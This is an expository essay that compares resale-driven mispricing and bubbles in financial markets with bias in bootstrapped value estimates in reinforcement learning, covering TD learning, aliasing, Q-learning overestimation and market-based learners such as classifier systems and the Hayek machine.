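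In the test for neglect, if the payoff rises by 1 and only private estimates reveal the rise, the price rises by $\mu^n$, which is severe neglect when $n$ is large. If the public forecast also rises by 1, the price rises by the full 1, however many resales there are. English buyers may have been able to put a substantial value on rent a century away because the length of a lease is public information, which every later buyer can read in the contract.

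The price can also be too high. If the true payoff were 90, the price with ten dates left would be 98.9. The traders also overreact to errors in public news. An error that raises the public forecast by 10 raises their average forecast of the payoff by 2, but raises the price with ten dates left by 8.9.

### When prices keep more of what traders know

The 11% is a worst case, because the simple formula assumes traders learn nothing from prices. In the example, anyone who knew the formula could infer a payoff of 110 from a price of 101.1. The full model of Allen, Morris and Shin therefore includes random changes in the asset's supply, which make prices noisy. Its traders are risk-averse, buy when young, sell when old, and learn from every past price.

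At every date but the last, the price averaged over the supply noise is still further from the payoff than the average forecast is. It approaches the payoff gradually. The simple formula becomes exact only in the limit where traders can learn nothing about the payoff from prices, for example because they are extremely risk-averse or the supply is extremely noisy. As traders become indifferent to risk, they can learn the payoff fully from prices, and the loss disappears.

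Prices also give more weight to the truth when traders have longer horizons. Allen, Morris and Shin compared short-lived traders with traders who stay until the payoff in a market with two trading dates and very noisy supply. With $\mu = 0.8$, the first price gives the truth a weight of 0.64 when traders are short-lived, while long-lived traders give it 0.8 at both dates. Some weight is lost even if traders are not literally short-lived, as long as some of them might have to sell early.

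Another limit of the original model is its assumption that demand from *liquidity traders* is unrelated from one date to the next. These traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to value, as when a fund has to sell shares to repay its investors. Cespa and Vives (2015), in *The Beauty Contest and Short-Term Trading*, let this demand persist in a market with two dates and short-term investors, and found that two stable outcomes can exist. One resembles the original result. In the other, the price is closer to the payoff than the average forecast is.

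The second outcome sustains itself. Suppose the first investors trade heavily on their private information, so that the first price already contains most of the news. Investors who see unusual demand at the second date then attribute it to liquidity traders, so it doesn't move the price much. This makes the resale price more predictable, and heavy trading safer for the first investors. If they trade cautiously instead, the same reasoning leads to the uninformative outcome. Persistence seems realistic, since studies of mutual funds and share prices have found it over quarters and even years.

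Patient investors don't guarantee informative prices either. Cespa and Vives (2012), in *Dynamic Trading and Asset Prices*, studied investors who care only about their final wealth, in a market where no one can predict part of the payoff. These investors still speculate on short-term price changes. They bet against unusual demand if it soon reverses, which leaves the price further from the payoff than average opinion is, but they follow demand that persists, which leaves the price closer.

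All these models simply give traders their private information. In 1992, Kenneth Froot, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein asked which information short-term traders would choose to gather. Suppose a share's value depends on two facts, and a trader has time to research only one before she must sell. If everyone else researches the first fact, the resale price will reflect only that one, and she earns nothing by discovering the second. Someone who could hold the share until the payoff would prefer to research the second fact, because the price doesn't reflect it yet. In their model, traders may even all study something unrelated to the share's value. Information can therefore be missing from prices even before any averaging, because nobody looked for it.

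Evidence from real markets doesn't settle how large these losses are. Allen, Morris and Shin note that a price's slow approach to the payoff would look like momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen over recent months to keep rising. But Cespa and Vives find momentum in their informative outcome and often in the uninformative one, so momentum alone doesn't show that prices reflect too little private information. Economists have also studied short-lived traders in laboratory markets, where the experimenter knows the payoff.

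### A single learner in an identical corridor

Chaining one-step estimates gives the right answer for a single learner with one complete set of information. Its estimate for the next state uses everything that its estimate for the present state uses, so the law of iterated expectations holds. But if the learner can't tell some of its states apart, its later estimates use less information, just as a trader's resale price is set by people who don't know what she knows.

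A short derivation, new here but close to published examples, shows how much it can lose. At the start of each run, a learner sees a red or a blue cue with equal probability. It then walks through a corridor of $k$ positions that look the same after either cue. At the end it receives a reward of 1 if the cue was red and 0 if it was blue. Rewards are not discounted, so the true value is 1 for the red cue and 0 for the blue cue.

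Half of all walks through the corridor end in a reward of 1, so every corridor position gets a value of ½. One-step TD trains each cue towards the value of the first corridor position, so both cues end up at ½ and the learner loses the information in the cue. A learner trained on outcomes connects each cue directly with the reward that followed and learns values of 1 and 0.

For values of $\lambda$ in between, consider the λ-return from the cue. The returns of one to $k$ steps all stop inside the corridor, at an estimate of ½. Their weights add up to $1-\lambda^k$. Only the remaining weight, $\lambda^k$, falls on the actual outcome $G$. So

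$$V(\text{cue}) = (1-\lambda^k)\,\tfrac12 + \lambda^k\,G.$$

This is the traders' formula with $\lambda$ in place of $\mu$ and $k$ in place of $n$. The average reward of ½ takes the place of the public forecast, and the outcome takes the place of the payoff. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and ten corridor positions, 11% of the difference between the cues remains. The table gives the difference for other cases, where the correct answer is always 1:

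| $\lambda$ | 5 positions | 20 positions | 100 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The length of the corridor makes no difference to one-step TD, because a single shared position is enough to erase the cue. The shared checkout page, which made TD assign every page design the same sale rate, was a corridor with one position. Distance matters indirectly, since a longer route has more places where the learner's state might not record how it got there.

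This neglect is permanent, unlike propagation delay. After a million runs, the one-step learner still values both cues at ½. The average residual is zero at each cue and at every corridor position, so further updates don't change the estimates on average. If the reward after red rises from 1 to 2, the learner's values for both cues rise by ½. The red cue's value should rise by 1, so its weight in the test for neglect is ½. The blue cue's value should not change.

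Suppose the learner can take a guaranteed 0.6 at the cue instead of entering the corridor. It always takes it, even after red, and looks short-sighted. If the offer is 0.4, it always refuses, even after blue, when the corridor leads to nothing. The learner correctly estimates the average value of the two futures but neglects the difference between them.

If the learner remembers the cue's colour, each corridor position becomes two separate states, and one-step TD converges to their correct values, 1 and 0. Setting $\lambda = 1$ also corrects the values of the cues, though it makes the targets noisier. It still leaves the corridor positions at ½, so it helps only with decisions the learner makes before it enters the corridor, and the learner needs memory for decisions inside it.

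### Detecting what a learner cannot see

Researchers call this problem partial observability, and they call states that a learner can't tell apart *aliased*. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) shows that one-step TD finds the correct values for a different world, in which each group of aliased states is a single state with average behaviour. Outcome training instead averages the true values of the aliased states. In the paper's main example, a T-shaped maze, the agent sees a colour at the start and then passes through identical squares to a junction, where the colour determines which way it should turn. The agent can no longer see the colour at the junction, so it can reliably turn the correct way only by remembering it.

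They turned the disagreement into a test, in which a designer trains two value estimates with different settings of $\lambda$ and compares them. In a Markov world, the estimates agree exactly. If the estimates disagree under any policy, they disagree under almost every policy, so the designer doesn't have to find a special one. In the corridor above, one-step TD and outcome training differ by ½ at each cue. The comparison doesn't require true values, so it can be used outside simulations.

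The test can miss a problem. Suppose an agent sees two colours in turn, and the correct choice at the end depends on whether they match. Neither colour predicts anything alone, so all the estimates equal the average outcome, zero, and training on outcomes doesn't reveal the value of the colours either. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues found that almost any random one-bit memory broke this symmetry and made the estimates differ.

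Aliasing can make a learner respond far too much to the future rather than too little, as in an example that Gözel (2026) solved exactly in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*. A controller tries to hold a quantity near zero while a hidden force pushes it around, and both the controller and its critic see only the current reading. The best controller of this kind incurs a penalty only 10.4% higher than an ideal controller's. But learning with a one-step TD critic settles on a controller whose penalty is 35% higher than that best controller's.

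The hidden force keeps replacing the movement that the controller removes, so a critic that receives only the reading greatly overestimates how long deviations last. Its value curve is about fifteen times too sharp, which greatly exaggerates the penalty for large deviations. As a result, the learning rule settles only when the controller pushes back about fifteen times too hard. In each of six simulated runs that started from the best setting, the controller drifted away from it, though none reached the predicted resting point before the run ended.

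Giving the critic the hidden force during training would remove the bias, even if the controller still received only the reading. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) proves a related result, that for critics that weight fixed features of the state, access to the full state eliminates the error terms that aliasing causes. This is practical in a simulator, where the designer knows the full state, but harder in the real world.

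### Does a long context solve the problem?

In principle, large language models escape this problem. A model that reads everything written so far still has the cue in its input at every later step, so its corridor positions are not identical. The full history of a run is always a Markov state, because it contains everything the learner could use to predict what comes next. Even facts that never appeared in the text cause no bias here. If nothing in the history distinguishes a run that will earn 1 from a run that will earn 0, then ½ is the best available estimate.

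But a critic can have the cue in its input and still not use it. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues used four hard tasks to train agents that had memory. In the largest version of one task, an agent explores a grid for valuable rocks and can leave at any time for a reward of 10. The ordinary agents with memory quickly learned to leave at once and never improved on that. Agents also trained to reduce the disagreement between estimates made with two values of $\lambda$ learned to do better. The ordinary agents could remember, but their training didn't teach them what to remember. In Gözel's experiments, adding memory of past readings didn't help, but making the learner look further ahead before relying on its estimates did. Gözel doesn't conclude that memory is useless in general.

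These networks were small and had to compress the past into a summary. A language model can access the cue directly, which should make the cue easier to use. I therefore treat these experiments as a warning, not as evidence that large models fail in the same way.

Even when a critic uses the cue, propagation delay remains. With exact memory, the red and blue corridors become separate chains, and for 100 positions and a step size of 0.1, one-step TD needs about 1,000 runs along each. Memory makes the fault temporary instead of permanent, but training may end before the fault is corrected.

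The objection also fails when the cue leaves the context. Developers of agents for long tasks often shorten or summarise old text once it no longer fits. If the summary omits the cue, the rest of the task is an identical corridor again. Most current training methods for language models also avoid the bias at the cue, but they do so by training on full outcomes instead of later estimates. That protects decisions made while the cue is in context, but not those made after it is gone.

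A long context doesn't help a learner that trains on the estimate of another learner with different information. Suppose one agent reads the cue and hands the task to a second agent without passing on the cue. The second agent correctly estimates the task's value at ½. If the first agent trains on that estimate, it will learn to value both cues at ½, even though it remembers the cue perfectly. It is like a trader who knows what an asset will pay but has to sell it to someone who doesn't. The agent would learn the correct values if it passed on the cue or trained on the final reward.

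## Bubbles and values that rest on resale

In the beauty contests, the price lost information about the payoff because of resale. Resale can also push a price above the value of all future payoffs. A share that pays 5 a year forever is worth 100 to investors who require a return of 5%. But an investor who buys it for 110 also earns 5%, as long as the next buyer pays 110.5 a year later.

### The extra solution of the pricing equation

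Write the price as the fundamental value $P^*_t$ plus an extra term $B_t$. The price and the fundamental value both satisfy the pricing equation, so the dividends cancel when we subtract one from the other:

$$B_t = \frac{E_t[B_{t+1}]}{R}.$$

The price can include any extra term that investors expect to grow at the required return. In the example, this term starts at 10 and reaches 115 after 50 years and 1,315 after 100. By then the share costs 1,415 and still pays a dividend of 5. Economists call this a *rational bubble* because every owner earns exactly the return she required.

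The growth can be irregular. Econ-ARK describes a version by Olivier Blanchard in which the bubble may burst in any year. If it survives each year with probability 0.9, it has to grow by 16.7% in the years it survives. A bubble of 10 then becomes either 11.67 or nothing, which averages 10.5. The bubble has only a 12% chance of lasting 20 years, but holding the share for one more year doesn't lose money on average.

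The end condition excludes both versions. It requires the expected price, discounted to today, to shrink to zero in the far future, but the discounted bubble stays at 10 at every horizon. Since the investor's one-year choice doesn't imply this condition, economists need other arguments for it. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives two. If trading stops on a known date, the last buyer will pay only for the remaining dividends. The buyer before her knows this, so he won't pay for a bubble either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier buyer back to the present. If trading never stops but the number of investors is finite, at least one of them must hold the share infinitely often. Her wealth grows without limit and she never spends it, so she would do better to sell some shares and consume more. Both arguments assume that investors agree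 about the share's value.

Prices also have limits. A negative bubble of 10 would push the price of the share below zero within 48 years, and owners would throw the share away rather than sell it at a negative price. Econ-ARK also gives the example of natural diamonds, whose price can't keep growing if manufacturers can make artificial ones at four times today's price.

Rational bubbles can survive if new buyers keep arriving, the supply of the asset is limited, and the economy grows at least as fast as the interest rate. Paper money is the closest real example, since people accept it only because they expect others to accept it later. If everyone knew that it would stop circulating on a fixed date, nobody would accept it just before then. Knowing this, nobody would accept it the day before that either, and so on back to the present, so it would be worthless now.

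Leases of over 700 years cost as much as freeholds, and according to *Why Bubbles Occur*, this held even during the housing boom of the mid-2000s. That counts against explaining the boom as a rational bubble, because a freehold could carry such a bubble but a lease can't, since it must eventually expire.

A price's path alone doesn't reveal a bubble. The same review cites a study of American industries between 1928 and 2012 that found 40 cases in which share prices more than doubled in two years. In 21 of them, prices fell by at least 40% within the next two years. In the other 19, prices rose by a further 46% on average over those two years.

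### When a learner's values have no fixed level

A TD learner's table can contain an extra term too. If its estimates equal the true values plus $b(s)$, all its average residuals are zero as long as

$$b(s) = \gamma\,E[b(s')].$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and no final state, adding the same constant to every value still satisfies the Bellman equation. Suppose a machine alternates forever between two states, earning 1 when it leaves A and losing 1 when it leaves B. The equation requires only that A be worth 1 more than B. A learner that starts both estimates at 0 and updates them together settles at 0.5 and −0.5. One that starts both at 100 settles at 100.5 and 99.5. More experience changes neither result. If somebody offers each learner 50 to stop, the first accepts, but the second refuses and keeps running a machine that earns nothing on average. If every run ended in a state with a known value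 of zero, that state would fix the constant.

With $\gamma$ below 1, the argument that made TD learning and outcome training agree also rules out any extra term in a finite table.

This argument doesn't apply to a share price, because the price can depend on the date, which makes every year a new state. A learner with a clock among its inputs could also represent a growing term. But its records must end somewhere, and its estimate for the last recorded state then determines the size of that term, as in the plantation records that ended before the felling.

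### Traders who disagree

In 1978 Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed how a price can exceed what any trader would pay to own an asset permanently. Werner (2026), in *Understanding Speculative Bubbles*, works through a symmetric version of their model. An asset pays a dividend of 0 or 1 each period, and the discount factor is 0.9. Two traders care only about average payoffs, and each has enough money to buy the whole supply. They disagree about what follows each dividend:

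| | Last dividend was 0 | Last dividend was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader 1's probability that the next is 1 | ¾ | ¼ |
| Trader 2's probability that the next is 1 | ¼ | ¾ |
| Worth to trader 1 if she could never sell | 4.66 | 4.34 |
| Worth to trader 2 if he could never sell | 4.09 | 4.91 |
| Market price | 6.75 | 6.75 |

After a dividend of 0, trader 1 is the more optimistic and buys the asset. She expects a dividend with probability ¾. If it comes, she collects it and sells to trader 2, who has now become the optimist. The price $p$ is therefore the same in both states and satisfies

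$$p = 0.9\left(\tfrac34 + p\right),$$

which gives 6.75. That is 37% more than the highest valuation in the table. Both traders believe that a dividend arrives half the time in the long run, but the price is right only for someone who expects one three quarters of the time for ever. Whoever holds the asset is always the person who is optimistic about the next dividend.

In the original example, one trader would pay more than the other to keep the asset for ever, whether the last dividend was 0 or 1. With a discount factor of 0.75, he would pay 1.45 after a 0 and 1.91 after a 1, but the prices are 1.85 and 2.08. He still sells the asset after every 0, because the other trader is then more optimistic about the next dividend.

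This bubble satisfies the end condition. The price equals the expected discounted dividends, calculated with the optimist's probability at every step. Even with a known final date, the bubble persists as long as the traders can still switch roles before then. It disappears only at the last trading date before the asset pays.

The model requires that nobody can sell short, which means borrowing the asset and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Bubbles* shows that when pessimists set the price, because they can sell short or because optimists lack the money to buy everything, the price in the original example falls to 1 after either dividend. In the symmetric example it would fall to 2.25. The same disagreement can therefore make an asset much too expensive or much too cheap, depending on who can trade.

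The traders in these examples never learn. QuantEcon's *Speculative Behavior with Bayesian Learning* describes a model by Stephen Morris in which they update their beliefs from the dividends. Two traders start with different but reasonable ways of representing complete ignorance about how often the asset pays. Both give a starting probability of ½, so the traders agree on the asset's value. Their probabilities become 0.67 and 0.75 after one dividend, or 0.33 and 0.25 after one period without a dividend. Each trader knows that the other will sometimes be more optimistic, and at an interest rate of 5% this makes the first price 8.85% higher than the value they agree on. The premium shrinks as they learn. After 60 dividends in 100 periods, their probabilities are 0.598 and 0.599. If one trader is always more optimistic, there is no premium, however much they disagree.

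Chinese put warrants are a real example. These contracts gave the right to sell a share at a fixed price within 6 to 24 months. Eighteen companies issued them in 2005 and 2006, and a rise in the stock market soon made them practically worthless. Investors still traded them at high prices, some more than 300 times as often as shares on the New York Stock Exchange, while short selling was banned. Because the warrants had fixed expiry dates, a rational bubble can't explain their prices. The technology boom of the late 1990s also combined heavy trading with limits on short selling, but Cochrane argues that investors paid extra for those shares because they were easy to trade, much as people hold money.

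### When overreaction passes through many resales

In *Diagnostic Bubbles*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) model large bubbles without a ban on short selling. Their traders overestimate the probability of outcomes that recent news has made more likely. When these traders value the asset by its final payoff, the price rises too far but stays tied to that payoff. When they value it by its next price, each trader also expects later buyers to overreact, and the price can become extremely high.

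The averaging formula from the beauty contests gives a rough estimate of the effect. In that example, public information suggested a payoff of 100, the true payoff was 110, and traders gave their private information a weight of 0.8. If they overreact by half, the weight rises to 1.2, and a trader who waits for the payoff expects 112 on average. With ten trading dates left, the price is $100 + 1.2^{10}\times 10$, or about 162. It falls to 125 with five dates left and 112 with one. Rational traders would have set a price of 101.1 with ten dates left, so a modest change in how people read news can make the chain exaggerate information instead of losing it. This could also contribute to the overreaction in long-dated swaps.

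### The maximum of noisy estimates

The Harrison–Kreps price takes the higher of two forecasts at every step. Q-learning also takes a maximum, over actions. Its target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s',a),$$

where $Q(s',a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ in the next state.

Suppose the next state offers ten actions that are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54. With two actions it would average 0.56, and with 100 actions 2.51. The learner picks an action partly because its error is positive, then uses that same estimate as the action's value.

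In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that the highest estimate can be too high even if the errors aren't independent. If all $m$ actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero and have a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions and a mean squared error of 1, that is at least ⅓. The source of the errors doesn't matter, so an inflexible network causes the same problem as random rewards.

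Bootstrapping then passes the excess back. Suppose every state has ten such actions, every reward is zero, and fresh errors of the same size appear at each update. The average estimate $b$ settles where

$$b = \gamma\,(b + 1.54).$$

This gives about 14 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 152 at $\gamma = 0.99$, although the true value of everything in this world is zero. The equation has the same form as the one for the price of 6.75, but an error of 1.54 enters at every step instead of a dividend that the optimist expected with probability ¾.

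Overestimating every value by the same amount does not affect the learner's choices. In practice the errors vary between actions and states, and bootstrapping spreads the resulting mistakes about which are better. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN on Atari games and compared its estimates with the rewards it then earned. The estimates were sometimes far too high, and in two extreme cases the game scores fell when the overestimation began. The games contained no randomness, so noisy rewards could not have caused the overestimation.

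### Double Q-learning

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. If their errors are independent, the first set's choice of an action doesn't make the second set's estimate for it more likely to be too high. For the ten worthless actions, the average target is then zero, which is correct.

When actions differ in value, however, double Q-learning underestimates the value of the best action. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9, and every estimate is off by 1 in either direction with equal probability. Ordinary Q-learning takes the highest estimate, which averages 10.25, more than the true 10. In double Q-learning, the worse action has the higher estimate in the first set a quarter of the time and is chosen, so the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages only 9.75.

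Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* that this pessimism can sustain itself. In their example, a learner can stay in one state and earn 1.1 per step, or move to another and earn 1 per step forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. Each estimate has a random error of up to 1 in either direction. A learner that already knows the right values never confuses the two actions, but a learner can also settle on a value of about 100.2 for the first state instead of 110.

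At that value, staying once and then continuing as before looks only 0.26 better than moving. The errors often hide this difference, so the learner picks the better action only 62% of the time. A program that behaved like this would earn about 100.2, so the estimate is accurate for the learner's own unreliable choices. Another false resting point is at about 101.2. Ren and colleagues compare such points to places where an optimiser slows down but isn't permanently trapped.

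Staying earns only 0.1 more per step, and nearly all of its advantage comes from distant steps. That advantage disappears from the estimate if the learner expects to choose badly later. A method that removes overvaluation can therefore cause a kind of neglect by making distant gains look too small.

Large networks also make it hard to obtain two independent sets of errors. Double DQN, the version that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed, uses the current network to pick the action and its lagging copy to value it. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that it still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of estimates that shared most of one network, which reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Two completely separate networks overestimated less and often underestimated, but their typical score was 23% above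 Double DQN's, compared with 31% for the shared network.

### How the two maximums differ

In the Harrison–Kreps market, trader 1 correctly forecasts the resale price and receives 6.75 from trader 2 when she sells. A Q-learner never collects the 152, because no one buys the state from it. It would find the error at once if it compared its estimate with the rewards that followed. Comparing her forecast with the next price would not show the trader any error, so she would have to count how often dividends actually followed a 0 or a 1.

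More data reduces the Q-learner's bias if it makes the estimates less noisy, but it helps in the market only if it changes the traders' beliefs. A second estimator wouldn't help in the market, because the other trader is equally sincere and will also pay 6.75 when his turn comes. A program whose sub-agents bid for control could have both honest disagreement between the bidders and random errors in each bid.

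### Laboratory markets with a known payoff

Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams (1988) created markets in which every trader knew the possible dividends and the number of periods, either 15 or 30. In one design, a share paid 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability in each of 15 periods, so it was worth 24 cents for every period left, or $3.60 at the start. Prices rose above this value and then crashed in 14 of the 22 experiments, though less often when the traders had experience. Bordalo and colleagues note that later experiments have commonly found the same predictable losses.

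Everyone knew the final date, so backward induction should have prevented these bubbles. A trader who doubts that others will reason back from that date may still buy in order to resell. But resale can't be the whole explanation, because Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott later prohibited it and still saw prices above the shares' value. Their result suggests that some people made mistakes. Thomas Palfrey and Stephanie Wang tested disagreement more directly by giving traders public signals that they could interpret differently. Werner considers their results strong evidence of speculative bubbles.

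Shinichi Hirota and Shyam Sunder (2007) varied how long traders stayed in the market. When traders held their shares until the final dividend, prices converged to the value of that dividend. When traders expected to leave earlier and receive a price for their shares instead, prices stopped tracking the dividend and followed no common path. These traders formed their expectations from past prices rather than by working backwards from the dividend.

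George Evans, Cars Hommes, Bruce McGough and Isabelle Salle (2022) instead varied how far ahead people forecast in markets where their forecasts determined the price. Each forecast covered either one period or ten. In markets with only short-horizon forecasters, prices strayed far from the fundamental value for a long time. Even a modest share of long-horizon forecasters was enough for prices to converge to it.

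A mistaken resale forecast raises today's price less when the sale is further away. If everyone expects to sell the share worth 100 for 120 next year, today's price is $(5+120)/1.05$, or 119, which nearly matches the mistaken forecast. If they expect to sell it for 120 in ten years instead, the price is 112, because ten years of dividends now make up part of it. Long-horizon forecasts in the experiment also varied more between people, which made it harder for participants to coordinate on the same wrong price.

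### Learning to hold a costly good

A value that rests on resale can also be correct. Lefebvre, Nioche and colleagues (2018), in *Contrasting temporal difference and opportunity cost reinforcement learning in an empirical money-emergence paradigm*, asked 53 people to trade three goods with computer-controlled partners. Participants earned 100 points when they obtained the good they could consume, and paid to store whatever they held. Their best strategy was to use a third good as money, accepting it even though it cost more to store because they could exchange it more easily later.

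People should always have accepted it, but did so only 39% of the time. Those who accepted it in more than half of cases had mostly learned to do so. The researchers fitted two learning models to the participants' choices, Q-learning and a model that also reduced the value of holding a good by the reward the participant had missed by not holding the alternative.

| How often people accepted the costly good | Observed | Q-learning | Missed-reward model |
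|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent accepters, overall | 77% | 67% | 76% |
| Frequent accepters, last opportunity | 86% | 78% | 85% |
| Others, overall | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| Others, last opportunity | 9% | 10% | 9% |

Both models described people better than the theory that they always choose optimally, but the missed-reward model fitted better than Q-learning. The experiment therefore only partly supports the idea that people learn to speculate by TD. Many participants did learn to avoid an immediate cost when accepting it would have earned them more later. They undervalued resale, whereas participants in the bubble experiments relied on it too much.

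### Language models as traders

Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2025) had language models trade in a type of market that produces bubbles when people trade in it. The models mostly priced the asset close to its fundamental value, and their strategies varied less than people's. Bubbles were small, both when all the traders were copies of one model and when different models competed.

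This is weak evidence about speculative value learners, because the asset's fundamental value was known and a model trained on finance textbooks can calculate it without learning anything from prices. A harder test would hide the dividends' pattern or pay the models only a resale price, as Hirota and Sunder did with people. Similar traders are also unlikely to disagree in the way the Harrison–Kreps model assumes, though they might all make the same wrong forecast.

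### What ties values back to outcomes

Small residuals can't rule out any of these faults, so each needs its own check:

| Source of the excess | How to detect it | What removes or reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational bubble, or a constant added to all values | Compare the value with the payoffs | A final payoff that every valuation takes into account |
| Disagreement with resale | Ask what each trader would pay if she could never sell | Holding until the payoff, or learning that ends the disagreement |
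| Maximum of noisy estimates | Compare the estimate with the rewards earned | Independent estimates, or training on outcomes |

Short selling can also remove the premium that disagreement adds to the price, but it may leave the price too low. A fixed final date ties the price back to the asset's underlying value only if traders reason backward from that date, and in the laboratory markets they often don't.

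Using true outcomes for even a fraction of updates can greatly reduce a learner's overestimates. In the world of worthless actions with $\gamma = 0.99$, suppose one update in ten uses the true total reward of zero. The average estimate then settles where $b = 0.9 \times 0.99\,(b + 1.54)$, which is about 12.6 instead of 152. With the same mix of updates, a constant added to every value must satisfy $b = 0.9b$ even when $\gamma = 1$, so it disappears completely.

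## Learning systems built as internal markets

Some programs contain a market in which sub-agents bid for the right to act, and each winner sells the state it produces to the next winner. A sub-agent's income is the next reward plus the proceeds of the next sale, so these systems are speculative value learners by design. Experiments with them show how much the payment rules affect the value of a distant reward.

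### How sub-agents buy and sell a state

The basic procedure repeats four steps:

1. Every sub-agent that can act in the current state names a bid.
2. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid to the previous winner.
3. The winner acts, which changes the state, and collects any reward.
4. The winner of the next auction pays it for the new state.

In the plantation example, suppose one sub-agent tends saplings, another thins young wood, and a third fells mature wood for a reward of 100. They bid 60, 75 and 90. The first pays its bid to the house, the second pays the first, and the third pays the second and collects the 100. Their profits are 15, 15 and 10. If a rival feller then bids 95, the thinner earns 5 more. Competing thinners can then afford to bid more for young wood, so the value of the felling moves back one sale at a time.

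Each winner's profit is

$$r + b' - b,$$

where $b$ is its own bid, $r$ the reward and $b'$ the next winning bid. This is the TD residual without discounting, with bids as the value estimates. Added up over a run, the payments between sub-agents cancel, and the profits equal the total reward minus the first bid. In the example, $15 + 15 + 10 = 100 - 60$.

### Holland's bucket brigade

In John Holland's classifier systems of the 1980s, the sub-agents are simple rules. Each has a condition, an action and a *strength*, which serves as its wealth. Suppose a rule always bids a fixed fraction $c$ of its strength $S$, so $b = cS$. After it wins, pays and gets paid, its strength is $S - b + r + b'$, and its next bid is

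$$b + c\,(r + b' - b).$$

With one rule active at a time, this is exactly the TD rule with a step size of $c$, so it has the same propagation delay. The patent *Method of controlling a classifier system* describes a method meant to shorten this delay by monitoring bid payments and creating new rules that carry rewards to early members of a chain faster.

Long chains also failed for reasons that plain TD learning doesn't share. Several of Holland's rules could be active at once, and they usually split the reward. Suppose a useful rule pays 90 for a state and earns 100 from it. If a useless rule bids 10 and becomes active at the same moment, each gets 50. The useless rule gains 40, and the useful one loses 40 and eventually goes broke. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how learners turn feedback into improvements, describes related parasites that grew rich by activating useful rules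 without contributing anything. Some researchers responded by abandoning payments between rules and judging whole sets of rules by their overall results, which meant giving up speculative valuation and training on outcomes.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that many sensible programs are unstable in such an economy. A rule survives only if, on average, its successor bids more than it does. A human programmer would naturally give urgent rules high bids, but an urgent rule followed by an ordinary one loses money each time it acts.

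### The Hayek machine

In Eric Baum's Hayek machine, one sub-agent at a time owns the whole world, and only the owner can act, collect the reward and sell. A parasitic sub-agent that does nothing must first buy the state, and can resell it only for what the unchanged state is worth. In the abstract of *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum reports that the market price comes to estimate the future reward from using a given sub-agent.

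Baum and Durdanovic state three conditions: everything belongs to some sub-agent, all sales are voluntary, and whatever one sub-agent pays, another receives (*credit conservation*). If all three hold and the sub-agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the world pays the whole system.

They tested the machine on a puzzle in which a program has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks. The program receives a reward only if the copy is right when it declares that it has finished. The machine solved almost all random puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high. On an easier version of the puzzle, TD learning with a neural network managed stacks of four blocks from the raw description and eight with a helpful hand-written feature. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the market, because the machine's sub-agents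 were evolved programs that could contain loops. One sub-agent could make many moves between two auctions, which shortened the chain of sales.

The control experiments are better evidence about the market itself. When Baum and Durdanovic let the system create money, it learned to exploit the loophole instead of solving puzzles. When taxes removed money too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random sub-agents. When they chose the winner by a lottery weighted by bids instead of always taking the highest bid, the system never solved more than six blocks.

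The bids also showed when the system had learned to value states. At first, the opening bid for a new puzzle was about as high as the last bid before the end, so the bids did not reflect how close a puzzle was to being finished. The two bids diverged at about the time the system began to solve puzzles effectively.

In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001) found a later version of the machine hard to reproduce. When they supplied five rules known to solve every puzzle, the system built stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 puzzles. When it had to find rules itself, it typically stopped improving at five blocks.

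It did better in a small maze where two positions looked identical but required opposite moves. Kwee and colleagues gave the sub-agents one bit of shared memory. After about 1,000 attempts, eight sub-agents remained, some of which set the bit before the others reached the confusing positions. Every bid had converged to 100, the reward for reaching the food, which is the correct value without discounting. But Kwee and colleagues also applied a TD update to the bids to speed up learning, so profits and bankruptcies alone may not have produced those values.

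### The deep market and the limits of wealth

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, describe a general version called the *deep market*. Its sub-agents can be any programs that map an observation to an action and a bid, and they can leave messages for later sub-agents as a form of memory. They argue that, in equilibrium, each sub-agent has an incentive to bid the true value of the state and to take the best action. They don't prove that the market reaches this equilibrium.

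Like the Hayek machine, the deep market caps each bid at the sub-agent's wealth, which can cause neglect of distant consequences. Suppose the only sub-agent that can fell mature wood has a wealth of 30. It bids 30 for a state worth 100, so the sub-agent that thins young wood has no reason to pay more than 30 for it, and saplings can't be worth more than 30 to their buyer either. If no other reward arrives along the way, the wealth of the poorest indispensable sub-agent limits the value of every earlier state. The problem lessens if the felling sub-agent wins often enough to get rich.

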